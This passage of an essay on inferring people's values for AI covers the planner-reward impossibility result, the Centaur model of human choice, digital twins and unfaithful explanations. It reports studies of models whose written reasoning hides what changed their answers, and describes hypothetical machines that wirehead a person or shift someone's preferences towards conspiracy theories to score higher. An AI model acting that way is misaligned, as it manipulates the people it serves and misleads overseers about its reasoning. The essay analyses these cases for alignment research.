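Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof is to choose the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Ada's behaviour is therefore compatible with loving dessert, hating it, or wanting something unrelated to it.

Acting in such ignorance can do harm. Suppose the machine has to decide once whether Ada gets dessert, and that one option is worth 1 to her and the other −1, but it doesn't know which. The wrong choice leaves her 2 worse off than the right one. If the machine tosses a coin, her expected loss is 1 whichever she wants, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that extends this to whole policies. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible.

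Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest one, a preference known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then built three explanations, which they call degenerate, from the policy itself.

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for Ada |
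|---|---|---|
| Outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and behaves as she does anyway |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does, lapses included |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

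All three predict her perfectly. They are also very simple. Let $K(p, R)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a planner and a reward function. Take any compatible pair, including the one that Ada's closest friends would call correct. Applying its planner to its reward produces $\pi$, and a few short instructions turn $\pi$ into any row of the table. If those steps never add more than $c$ bits, then

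$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \le K(p, R) + c.$$

This holds for every compatible pair, including the simplest. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most $c$ bits longer than the shortest explanation, so Occam's razor can give only a weak reason to reject it.

They also proved that simplicity barely distinguishes a person's wishes from their opposite. Given a pair $(p, R)$, define a new planner $-p$ that reverses the sign of any reward and then applies $p$. The pair $(-p, -R)$ produces the same policy because the two minus signs cancel, and they make the program only slightly longer. In the dessert formula, with $\beta = 1$ and a utility difference of 0.85 in favour of declining, Ada declines seven times in ten. With $\beta = -1$ and a difference of 0.85 in favour of accepting, she declines just as often, but now she prefers dessert and tends to choose what she likes less.

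Further questions don't help at this stage because the proof starts from the complete policy. Everything Ada would say is already in $\pi$, including her replies to "Why did you decline?" and "Was that a mistake?", and the degenerate pairs predict those replies as well. (The proof uses policies without randomness, but a footnote extends it to pseudo-random ones such as Ada's dinners.)

One limit of this result is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation of Ada is the single character 0. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which $c$ is small, and acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is an open problem. Another limit is that explanations of "comparable" complexity can still differ in probability. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, one that is ten bits shorter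 is about a thousand times likelier. But a ten-bit difference in length may depend more on the programming language than on Ada.

They also give arguments, but no proof, for their conjecture that the correct explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. A correct planner would have to record the exact strength of each of a person's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Someone also has to decide what counts as a bias, and people's judgments about that vary with culture and even with the order of the questions. If the conjecture is right, a machine that relies on simplicity will favor the degenerate explanations over the correct one. Without the conjecture, we can only say that simplicity gives the machine no strong reason to reject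 them.

Even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every environment isn't enough to infer their rewards, because the person may be acting suboptimally in any of them. The most familiar ambiguities are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, and researchers can resolve some other ambiguities by watching someone who acts optimally in many environments.

### Ada under the electrodes

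A complete policy also covers situations in which someone has tampered with Ada. In the poll of simulated people, a wireheaded Ada reported a satisfaction of 10. She may still be rational and now want to stay in bed, or she may want what she always wanted while the device has taken over her behaviour. Both explanations predict the 10, and Armstrong and Mindermann use pairs like these to define what it means for a machine to override someone's preferences.

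Even a small doubt about which wishes are real can be dangerous. Suppose the machine assigns a 95 per cent probability to Ada's original wishes being her real ones, and 5 per cent to any wishes she shows after stimulation being just as real. Her ordinary life would be worth 10 by her original wishes. The machine could instead give her a wish so easy to satisfy that life in bed would be worth 300 by the new wish and 0 by the old ones. The expected value of the bed is then $0.05 \times 300 = 15$, which is more than 10, so the machine switches on the device. These numbers are invented, but the machine has the same incentive whenever the new wish is easy enough to satisfy.

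### Looking inside the model

The theorem concerns behaviour, but researchers could also examine the inside of a brain emulation. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in a poker example. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds the two remaining tens. He has been betting confidently. She calls, so she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and think, from the odds, that he probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his manner, that he does have them. She makes the same move in both cases, although her goals are opposite.

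If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But the reader could tell the two versions apart only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represented her chance of winning, and a brain has no labels on its parts. Researchers could also watch what Alice does when she already knows Bob's cards, but they would still have to assume that she acts on her wishes in that case.

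The commenter's proposal to apply Ada's mechanisms directly has the same problem. If the machine applied all of them, it would be running her model, including her lapses and guilt. To apply only the part that evaluates futures, it would have to distinguish that part from the rest, and there may be no such part.

### Doing better than imitation

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, reached a similar conclusion from a more practical direction. He imagined giving a machine unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then asking it to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the easy version of the problem because it removes the difficulty of gathering data, but he thought it was still far from solved.

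Christiano wrote that a perfectly accurate model "will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther". If Ada invests her savings badly, a perfect imitation of Ada will invest them badly too. To do better for her, the machine needs an account of her mistakes to separate the behaviour it should discard from the behaviour it should keep. Researchers can train a twin by comparing its answers with Ada's, but they have no equivalent record of which answers were mistakes. Christiano also doubted that such an account would be any easier to write than a complete model of her behaviour.

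He did think that goal inference works in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave fairly rationally and a simple model of error is about right. A machine can infer that Ada wants to arrive quickly and safely and that her wrong turns were mistakes. He thought it probably wouldn't work for designing a city or running a company, and the sale of her father's house seems closer to those. Her hesitation might be a bias towards leaving things as they are, or it might be loyalty, and the machine would have to treat these in opposite ways.

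### Things Ada cares about but cannot see

Some of what Ada wants may not affect her choices, even if she never makes a mistake. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagined a machine that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country the pictures don't show, so the person ranks that world about as highly as the others. If some pictures include news reports of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low, the machine may learn to keep the killings out of the news. A perfect simulation of the person would give the same rankings, so the machine could learn the same thing from it.

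Wentworth's explanation is that people's values concern latent variables, which are things they infer rather than observe directly. Ada wants her pupils to be happy, not just to look happy. But she has to act on her own estimate of their happiness, so her behaviour can't show how she values the difference between that estimate and the truth. It also can't show how she values things that none of her choices affect. She may hope that a childhood friend who emigrated is doing well, though nothing she does will ever affect the friend. Ada would mention this hope if someone asked, but the machine would then be relying on the assumption that she means what she says.

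Letting Ada rank the machine's actions instead of pictures of their results helps only if she can foresee those results. She may lack the concepts to do so. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of explaining genetic engineering to someone from a premodern society.

Ada may also care about something that doesn't exist. Suppose she wants her father's ghost to be at peace. A machine that uses her picture of the world will plan around ghosts, but a more accurate picture contains nothing that corresponds to what she cares about. A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* answered that people already have ways of coping with discoveries like this, and that the machine should learn which ways they would endorse. That seems right in this case, since someone who stops believing in ghosts can still tend a grave. But a record of everything Ada would do doesn't identify which of her possible changes of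 mind she would endorse.

### Preferences without their reasons

So far, the machine has been looking for a set of numbers that represent what Ada wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even the correct numbers would leave out her reasons. In the theory of rational choice, a preference ranks two options without recording why one is better. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons, using concepts such as honesty, beauty or health that both describe and evaluate a thing. Without those reasons, a machine is unlikely to extend someone's preferences to new options in ways the person would endorse.

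They propose a model of decision-making with separate stages. Applied to the offer for her father's house, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Evaluate.** Ada judges the offer by each of her values separately: the money, her brother's home, her father's memory.
2. **Commensurate.** She weighs these judgments against each other as far as she can. Some may remain impossible to compare.
3. **Decide.** She acts on whatever ordering results, even if it is incomplete.

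A utility function would assign one number to selling the house and another to keeping it, so it can't represent a case where neither option is better but the two aren't equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a choice between a democracy in which you risk severe poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom. They add that rewards summed moment by moment can't easily express the value of keeping a promise, because whether an act keeps a promise depends on what was said earlier.

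*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) objects that developers have used preferences in place of values when training chatbots, and that current methods treat those preferences as unchanging and the same for everyone. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that writing values down as text isn't enough either, because unstructured text doesn't include a particular account of how values work. It recommends "thick" models of value, which build in more of that structure.

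These criticisms explain why a list of Ada's preferences would be a poor guide to a new situation, but the planner-reward result still applies. Dividing her decision into stages gives the machine more parts to identify, and many combinations of values and weights would produce the same choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may not provide enough information about the concepts behind them.

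### Assuming how people go wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann thought the task might still be possible. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Since behaviour and simplicity can't justify those judgments, people must share further assumptions, which the two researchers call normative. A machine could use these assumptions too. For example, Ada's friends would reject the suggestion that she hates everything she does, and a programmer could make the machine rule it out.

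Some assumptions let a machine infer much more from a person's choices. The proofs in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) concern a machine that watches someone who is still learning. If it assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can identify their preferred action in each situation but cannot, in general, learn how they rank the others. If it assumes Boltzmann rationality, under which people make small mistakes more often than large ones, it can use those mistakes to estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each situation.

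The estimate's accuracy depends on this assumption, though. Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. If Ada gives in to dessert whenever she is tired, the machine will assign dessert a higher value for her at those times. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore advises caution about the reward models used to train chatbots. These models can produce useful behaviour, but the choices they are trained on only partly determine the rewards.

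In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether researchers can reduce the mismatch by getting people to express preferences in a way that better fits the algorithm's assumptions. This could make the answers easier to interpret, but a simulation of Ada would then have to predict how she answers after coaching.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more flexible assumption called resource rationality. It treats many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and attention, and gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. They think it may avoid the problem with assuming simplicity. In the dessert case, the machine would give more weight to the order Ada placed the day before than to her choice at the table, and conclude that she wants to be healthy. That is probably right for most people,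 but it would be wrong if Ada's guilt grew the longer she thought about food, and the machine can't determine from her policy alone whether it does.

### Consulting the model and never extracting a goal

Another reply is to stop looking for Ada's goal and keep asking her twin what to do. This is what made Dolores's proposal attractive, and the planner-reward result doesn't rule it out, since the machine needs only the policy. Wentworth also treats a machine that purely imitates people as the major exception to the pointers problem. If a buyer's offer expires tonight while Ada is at sea, a perfect twin's "no" correctly predicts her answer, even if no one can explain it.

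The twin has the limit that Christiano described. It will approve the investments Ada would approve and miss the flaws she would miss. This is probably acceptable for routine business, since she would have done no better herself. It is less acceptable when the machine devises plans too complicated for her to judge.

The machine also has to decide when to ask. The twin accepts dessert three times in ten when asked at the table and never when asked the day before, and both answers are accurate. Choosing between them means deciding which situation Ada's answer counts in, and that decision relies on an assumption about her mistakes, even if nobody writes it down.

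### Asking for reasons

The machine could also ask the twin why. Suppose the twin answers that Ada refuses to sell the house because her brother lives there. The machine can check this by asking whether she would sell at a higher price, and whether she would sell if her brother moved out. If the answers fit the stated reason, the machine has learned something that the refusal alone didn't contain, which it can use when an unexpected offer arrives.

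A perfect twin would also repeat any mistake that Ada makes about herself. If guilt stops her eating dessert but she sincerely says the reason is health, the twin will say the same. Trusting reasons that she gives sincerely and that match her other answers is therefore still an assumption, but a modest one that people make whenever they take a friend's word for what she wants. It extends to the twin only if the twin gives Ada's own reasons. A language model can correctly predict that she will refuse dessert and then give a reason that many people would give but she would not.

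## Do simulated people answer for the reasons the real people have?

Researchers can test a model's reasons by changing one feature of a case at a time and checking whether its answer changes when the person's does. In the invented example below, Ada's reason for keeping the house is again her brother. One model bases its answer on this reason, another on an assumption that she finds the price too low, and a third only on the fact that she turns most offers down.

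| Change to the offer | Ada | Knows about the brother | Assumes the price is too low | Knows she usually refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Different typeface | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Price doubles | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
| Brother moves out | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |

The third model gets three of the four rows right without any information about the house. It gets only the last row wrong, so a test that never varies the brother's address would not reveal the problem.

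A cruder test is to delete information. If someone removes every mention of the house and the model predicts Ada's answers just as well, it can't have been relying on those details. Critics used this test on Centaur, the best-known language model trained to predict human choices.

### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) wrote out the records of 160 psychology experiments as plain text. The records cover 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. Each transcript gives the instructions a participant received, then what they saw, what they chose and what happened next in each round. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict only the choices in these texts, and called the resulting model Centaur.

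The researchers trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. If a model gave probability $p$ to the choice a participant made, its score for that choice was $-\ln p$, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.64. Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58, and the models psychologists had designed for particular tasks averaged 0.56. Centaur beat these specialised models in all but one experiment. Some of its lead is probably because the specialised models used one set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur could pick up a participant's habits from earlier in the session.

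The team also changed things that shouldn't matter much. Centaur's training included a game about spaceships that travel to planets in search of treasure. When the game was about magic carpets instead, Centaur scored 0.51 and Llama 0.63 (lower is better). With three slot machines to choose from, a number that never appeared in its training, Centaur scored 0.42 and Llama 0.62. Centaur also did better than Llama on logic questions, which the team had deliberately left out of the training data.

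### Taking the task away

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the description of the task from the participant's earlier choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models when the prompt described no task, and on other tasks it did worse than them when the earlier choices were removed. People often repeat or alternate their choices, so a model can predict the next keypress fairly well from the last few, as the third model in the table does.

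In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tried three changes to the four tasks where Centaur had done best. In one task, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens and press one key to plant a tree or another key to reject it.

- **No instructions.** The researchers kept only the round-by-round record. Centaur beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
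- **Misleading instructions.** They told Centaur always to output the letter J. It carried on predicting the participants' real choices, and again beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- **Keypresses only.** They deleted everything except the choices. Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks.

Centaur did best with the full text on every task, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed. They still concluded that it doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical patterns.

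The misleading instruction seems weaker evidence than it looks. A real participant who received that order would presumably press J. But the text given to Centaur still contained the choices of someone who had never received it, so it showed a person apparently ignoring the order round after round, and the sensible prediction is that they will keep ignoring it. Missing instructions are also easy to work around when the record shows, for example, that rejecting a tree earned nothing and planting it would have earned 50 points. The keypress result is harder to explain this way, because a string of letters doesn't mention trees.

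Centaur's developers hadn't answered questions about these tests when Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* appeared. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks don't refute the wider programme but do "shift the burden of proof". The closest thing to a reply is *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, May 2026). On new tasks, Centaur predicted people better than the model it was built from, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Centaur is therefore unlikely to have merely memorised particular experiments, but it could still be using the shortcut, since an ability to spot patterns in keypresses would help with new tasks too.

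### Which information the predictions depend on

The most thorough deletion test comes from Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They didn't test Centaur itself. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and removed information from the prompts in stages, using eight of the models and 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived. With $k$ possible answers, a model that gives each the same probability scores $\ln k$, so the fraction it retains is

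$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{score after deletion}}{\ln k - \text{original score}}.$$

For example, if there are two options and a model's score worsens from 0.44 to 0.48, $R = (0.69 - 0.48)/(0.69 - 0.44) = 0.84$.

| What the model could read | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| The same layout, with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points" | −0.12 |
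| Earlier choices and a list of the possible answers | −0.26 |

A negative value means that the model did worse than guessing. On average, the earlier choices weren't enough, and the models also needed information about what participants had seen and what had happened to them. Oh and Gobet say that Xie and Zhu's result from choices alone holds for the two tasks it came from but not across the 27. Some of the loss may come from the odd wording, because a model might predict badly when given a record full of vague phrases unlike anything it was trained on.

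A second test changed only the order of earlier rounds. In one experiment, participants picked the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the previous sets carried no information. Shuffling those sets barely affected the predictions. In another, participants chose between money now and more money later, and each offer depended on their last answer. Shuffling those rounds did change the predictions, as it should.

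This is fairly good evidence that models of this kind use the information participants used. It doesn't show that they use it in the same way, and Oh and Gobet write that their models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". The models also did much worse on unfamiliar experiments, where only three of the fourteen beat the best model without the special training. Selling a family home is much further from their training than another laboratory game.

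### When the model has to continue by itself

In most of these tests, the model predicts one choice at a time and is then shown what the person really did. If Ada is at sea for a month, her twin gets no such corrections, and each of its answers may depend on its earlier ones. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur without corrections on a slot-machine game, and its average result of 54.1 was close to people's 52.8.

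Namazova and colleagues (2025) report less favourable results in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. On another version of the slot-machine game, Centaur predicted people's next choices about as well as a specialised model, but its behaviour was less human-like when it played by itself. They also gave it a test it had not been trained on, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people have to work out a hidden sorting rule that changes without warning. Centaur stuck to old rules after they had stopped working, and abandoned rules that still worked, much more often than people do.

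In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) object that Centaur isn't constrained by the basic limits of a human mind, so simple changes to an experiment can make it behave in wildly implausible ways. They found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. They add that a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. Binz partly agreed, telling The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind.

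A human-like memory may not matter for Ada's purposes. A twin that never forgets a digit could still weigh her brother's home against the money as she does. Memory matters more when its limits are part of how she decides, for example if she compares only the first three offers because she can't keep ten in mind.

### Adding facts about the person

Centaur's training data contain little about individuals, and each participant took part in only one experiment. So researchers can't use the data to tell whether a person who is cautious in one task is cautious in the next. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) uses a new dataset of about 273,000 decisions by people who each did several tasks, which lets researchers predict a person's choices in one task from their choices in another.

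A simpler approach is to tell the model about the person. Binz and colleagues (2026) added short interviews to the prompts, giving facts such as age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis, and checked whether this improved predictions of that person's choices. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations across models, which is practically nothing. It was no larger in experiments on child and adolescent development, where age is known to matter, so the models apparently couldn't use a relevant fact even when they had it.

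A finding in the same paper may help explain why the twins in the mega-study were too rational. The further training that turns a language model into a chatbot made it worse at predicting people, and questions about reasoning were among the worst affected. Developers reward chatbots for correct answers, but people's habits and biases lead them to many wrong ones.

### Finding a rule that people can read

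A model may help someone find the criteria people use even if its own workings can't be interpreted. In the 2025 paper, Binz and colleagues looked at an experiment in which participants chose between two products using four experts' ratings, knowing that some experts were more reliable. They used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices. The proposed explanation was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, if there is a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This strategy fitted the choices better than the three in the original study, but Centaur predicted them better still.

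The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur had predicted and the rule had missed, in which people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the strict tie-break with a weighted mixture of the two strategies. On a measure of fit where lower is better, DeepSeek-R1's rule had scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The new rule scored 71.7, and anyone reading it can see what would change a person's choice.

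*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) looks for such theories in choices that Centaur simulated. Some of the theories also held for real people in a task similar to the product experiment. The paper recommends using human participants when a task is very different from those Centaur was trained on.

### Choosing the evidence for each prediction

The rule about expert ratings describes a group, but Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, tried to show what each individual prediction was based on. They used the pricing task from *Twin-2K-500*, in which people said whether they would buy each of 40 products at the price shown.

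1. A language model read the questions and proposed six kinds of personal evidence that might affect the answers.
2. The researchers added each kind to the twins' prompts and kept it only if the predictions improved. Two survived. One was how freely a person spends, based on four of their survey answers, and the other was whether they prefer unusual brands, based on three.
3. The system wrote a rule for when each kind of evidence applies and which way it should push the answer. For example, a taste for unusual brands should count against a product only if its brand is clearly mainstream.

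The researchers developed the rule on 20 people and 20 products, then tested it on 30 other people and 20 other products. The twins ran on GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. Each person had answered twice, so they scored the twins against both sets of answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy, first answers | Accuracy, second answers |
|---|---|---|
| Full survey record | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| Seven survey answers and the rule | 62.3% | 62.6% |
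| Rejected evidence in place of the chosen two kinds | 57.1% | 55.8% |

Accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points, although the twins were given far less text. With the wrong evidence, the gain disappeared. But people repeated their own answers 85 per cent of the time, and the twins with the rule still fell well short of that. On questions about cognitive biases, none of the nine kinds of evidence tested made a detectable difference.

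One participant had said that they avoid brands most people buy. When given the full record, the twin bought a packet of Great Value chicken wings for $12.98. When given the rule, it declined, as the participant had. A supermarket's owner could read the twin's reason in the rule, but the participant might have declined for a different reason, such as not liking chicken. Deng and colleagues say they haven't shown that their rule causes anyone's choice. Testing that would require putting a less familiar label on the same wings and asking the participant again, but the study used answers people had already given.

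### Describing how the person decides

A second study, *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026), gave twins a description of how the person makes decisions. A language model read the survey records of 100 people and wrote three profiles of each person. The first covered the person's background and beliefs, the second covered how they decide (such as how much they enjoy thinking, how well they tolerate uncertainty and whether they keep looking for the best option), and the third covered what they value. The twins then answered questions from all 17 tasks in *Twin-2K-500*.

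The simulated people were more accurate with all three profiles than with the full record, by 1.27 percentage points on one small model and 1.19 on another. Most of this gain came from the profile of values, which raised accuracy by 1.44 and 1.22 points when added to the other two. Adding the decision procedure to the other two changed accuracy by +0.59 and −0.17 points, neither of which was statistically significant.

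The gains depend heavily on the shopping questions, which made up a third of the score. If each of the 17 tasks counts equally, only one of the two overall gains remains significant. People's decision procedures may still matter, because the study tested only descriptions of their general style, which a language model inferred mainly from questionnaires and test answers. These descriptions are much vaguer than a person's criteria. Knowing that Ada enjoys thinking, for example, wouldn't help much in predicting how she would weigh her brother's home against a high price.

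### How people reason about kidneys

Interviews can get closer to the criteria people use. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews in which twenty people explained their judgments about which patient should receive a kidney. Researchers often represent such judgments with a model that gives each feature of a patient a fixed weight and adds up the results. The participants gave features different weights, but they also used shortcuts to simplify the comparison, changed their minds, and were sometimes unsure of their answers.

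A shortcut can look exactly like a set of weights until an unusual case comes up. Imagine someone who gives the kidney to the patient with more children and considers life expectancy only to break a tie. A simple model might score each patient as

$$\text{score} = \text{years of life gained} + 5 \times \text{number of children}.$$

If the patients in the training examples never differ by as much as five years, the model and the person agree on every example. They disagree when one patient would gain 20 years and has no children, while another would gain 5 years and has one child. The model scores these patients 20 and 10 and picks the first, but the person picks the second.

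Fixed weights also leave out doubt. Someone who is torn between two patients and someone who cares about neither might both choose the first patient half the time. A model that treats inconsistency as random error would describe them the same way, although the person who is torn might want more information before anyone acts on their answer.

### Whether a model's explanation is true of the model

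A simulated person can give reasons for its answers, but those reasons may have little to do with how it reached them. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models a few example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern.

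Models that write out long reasoning before they answer have the same problem to some extent. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the answer. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and in DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, though, and written reasoning can influence a model's answers. Oh and Gobet cite work on risky choices in which it affected how accurately a model predicted people.

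A twin's explanation of why Ada refuses can be wrong in two ways. It might cite her brother when the twin's prediction depended on her age. Or it might correctly cite her age as the basis for the prediction, when age isn't Ada's reason. Removing the brother from the prompt would catch the first error, since the prediction wouldn't change. To catch the second, someone has to find out from Ada what her reason is.

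### People misreport their reasons too

Ada may not know her own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned the position of the stockings.

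A twin that had learned to favour the right-hand pair would be closer to what drove these shoppers than one that based its choice on the quality of the knit. The shoppers would give a different explanation, but they would be wrong. So if Ada says she refused because of her brother, but her twin's prediction depends on the price, we can't tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong about why she refused.

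Changing the price and the brother's address would reveal Ada's reasons, but nobody can rerun a house sale with those details changed. Ada can say what she would have done, but she may be as wrong about that as she was about why she made her actual choice. Small, repeated choices like groceries are easier to test, but a mistake about her reasons also matters least there.

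## Which of a person's judgments should a simulation reproduce?

Suppose Ada's twin answered exactly as she would, and for the same reasons. Its makers would still have to decide which of her answers it should give, because her answers change over time. On Sunday evening, for example, she asks the machine that runs her household to wake her at six so she can swim before work. At six on Monday, she tells it to let her sleep.

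| Target | When Ada gives the answer | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| What she says now | Sunday evening, making plans | Swim at six |
| What she chooses now | Monday at six, in bed | Sleep |
| What she reports after living with the result | After a month of early swims | She was tired at school and wishes she had slept |
| What she would say after reflection | After thinking about her health, her sleep and her job | Swim, but after work |

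A twin that answers "swim at six" accurately reproduces what Ada says on Sunday but is wrong by the other three measures. Better data about her wouldn't change this, because all four answers are hers.

### Wanting something and being glad of it

People's choices and their later reports can differ within a month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). Participants talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

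In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. But people who talked to the relationship-seeking versions became more attached to them, felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and grew more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The month of conversations had no discernible benefit for their psychological or social health. A simulation that reproduced their first ratings would overestimate how much they enjoyed the chatbot later, and one that reproduced what they sought out would miss that they were enjoying it less.

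In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found a similar tension in ordinary use of the chatbot Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might leave them with false beliefs, or with judgments and actions that don't reflect their own values. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers usually couldn't see what happened after a conversation, so we don't know how many of the people who approved later changed their minds.

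### The heroin case

Dolores's poll of simulated people aims to reproduce the reports people would give later, and it gives their present choice no weight of its own. Her machine therefore stops someone from trying heroin if the satisfaction they would lose over the years outweighs their annoyance at being stopped.

The result depends on how far ahead the machine looks. The person might report a satisfaction of 9 in their first year on heroin and 3 in every later year. If the machine stopped them, they might report 5 in the first year, because they would be annoyed, and 7 in every later year.

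| Years counted | Total if they take heroin | Total if the machine stops them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 15 | 19 |
| 10 | 36 | 68 |

If the machine looks one year ahead, it lets people take heroin, and if it looks three or more years ahead, it intervenes. Most people would prefer the longer view here, but this case is easy because heroin leaves people miserable and able to say so. If heroin left them reporting that they had never been happier, the same machine would give it to them.

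Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how this goes wrong with a man called Bob, who doesn't want a recommendation system to show him conspiracy theories. Showing him one is worth −100 by his present preferences, but it turns him into a believer, and by a believer's preferences each further one is worth 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, then after $n$ conspiracy theories the total is

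$$-100 + 100(n-1) = 100(n-2).$$

From the third one onwards, the system does better by converting Bob than by leaving him alone. By replacing his preferences, it has satisfied the ones he had at every moment except the first. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the general point that if alignment only means satisfying expressed preferences, it can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want.

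### A veto for the present self

Dolores saw a version of this problem and added a safeguard. Before the machine counts a future Ada's satisfaction, it shows that future Ada to a model of Ada as she is today and asks whether the future Ada seems like a "valid continuation" of the present one. If the model's answer is no, the machine replaces the future Ada's score with zero. If the answer is no for Ada, Ben and Carla in the future where they lie in bed with devices in their brains, the average for that future falls from 10 to 0, and the ordinary future scores highest, with 7.

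This is closer to a penalty than a veto, because the machine still takes an average. Suppose it could put a drug in the water supply that made everyone perfectly content. If eight in ten accepted their drugged successors and two refused, the average would be $(8 \times 10 + 2 \times 0)/10 = 8$. That is higher than 7, so the machine would drug all ten. Another commenter asked whether the machine should instead rule out any future containing a rejected successor, and whether approval might come in degrees. Dolores hadn't decided, but she thought it would depend on how detailed the models were and whether they could realise that they were models.

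She later required every past version of a person to approve, not only the present one, because a machine might otherwise create new people and then turn them into something that always reports happiness. The rule also stops a machine from gradually changing an existing person in the same way. If each Ada had to satisfy only the Ada of the day before, the machine could lead her to the bed in steps so small that she accepted all of them. But the rule also means that Ada at sixty needs the consent of Ada at fifteen, who may have disapproved of people who run schools.

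### Who may reject whom

A commenter objected that if people can veto a wireheaded successor because they don't want to be wireheaded, a racist can veto a tolerant successor because they don't want to be tolerant. The commenter concluded that a successor's values can't determine whether they are a valid continuation of the original person. Core personality traits didn't seem to the commenter to work either, since we expect those to change too in anyone who lives long enough.

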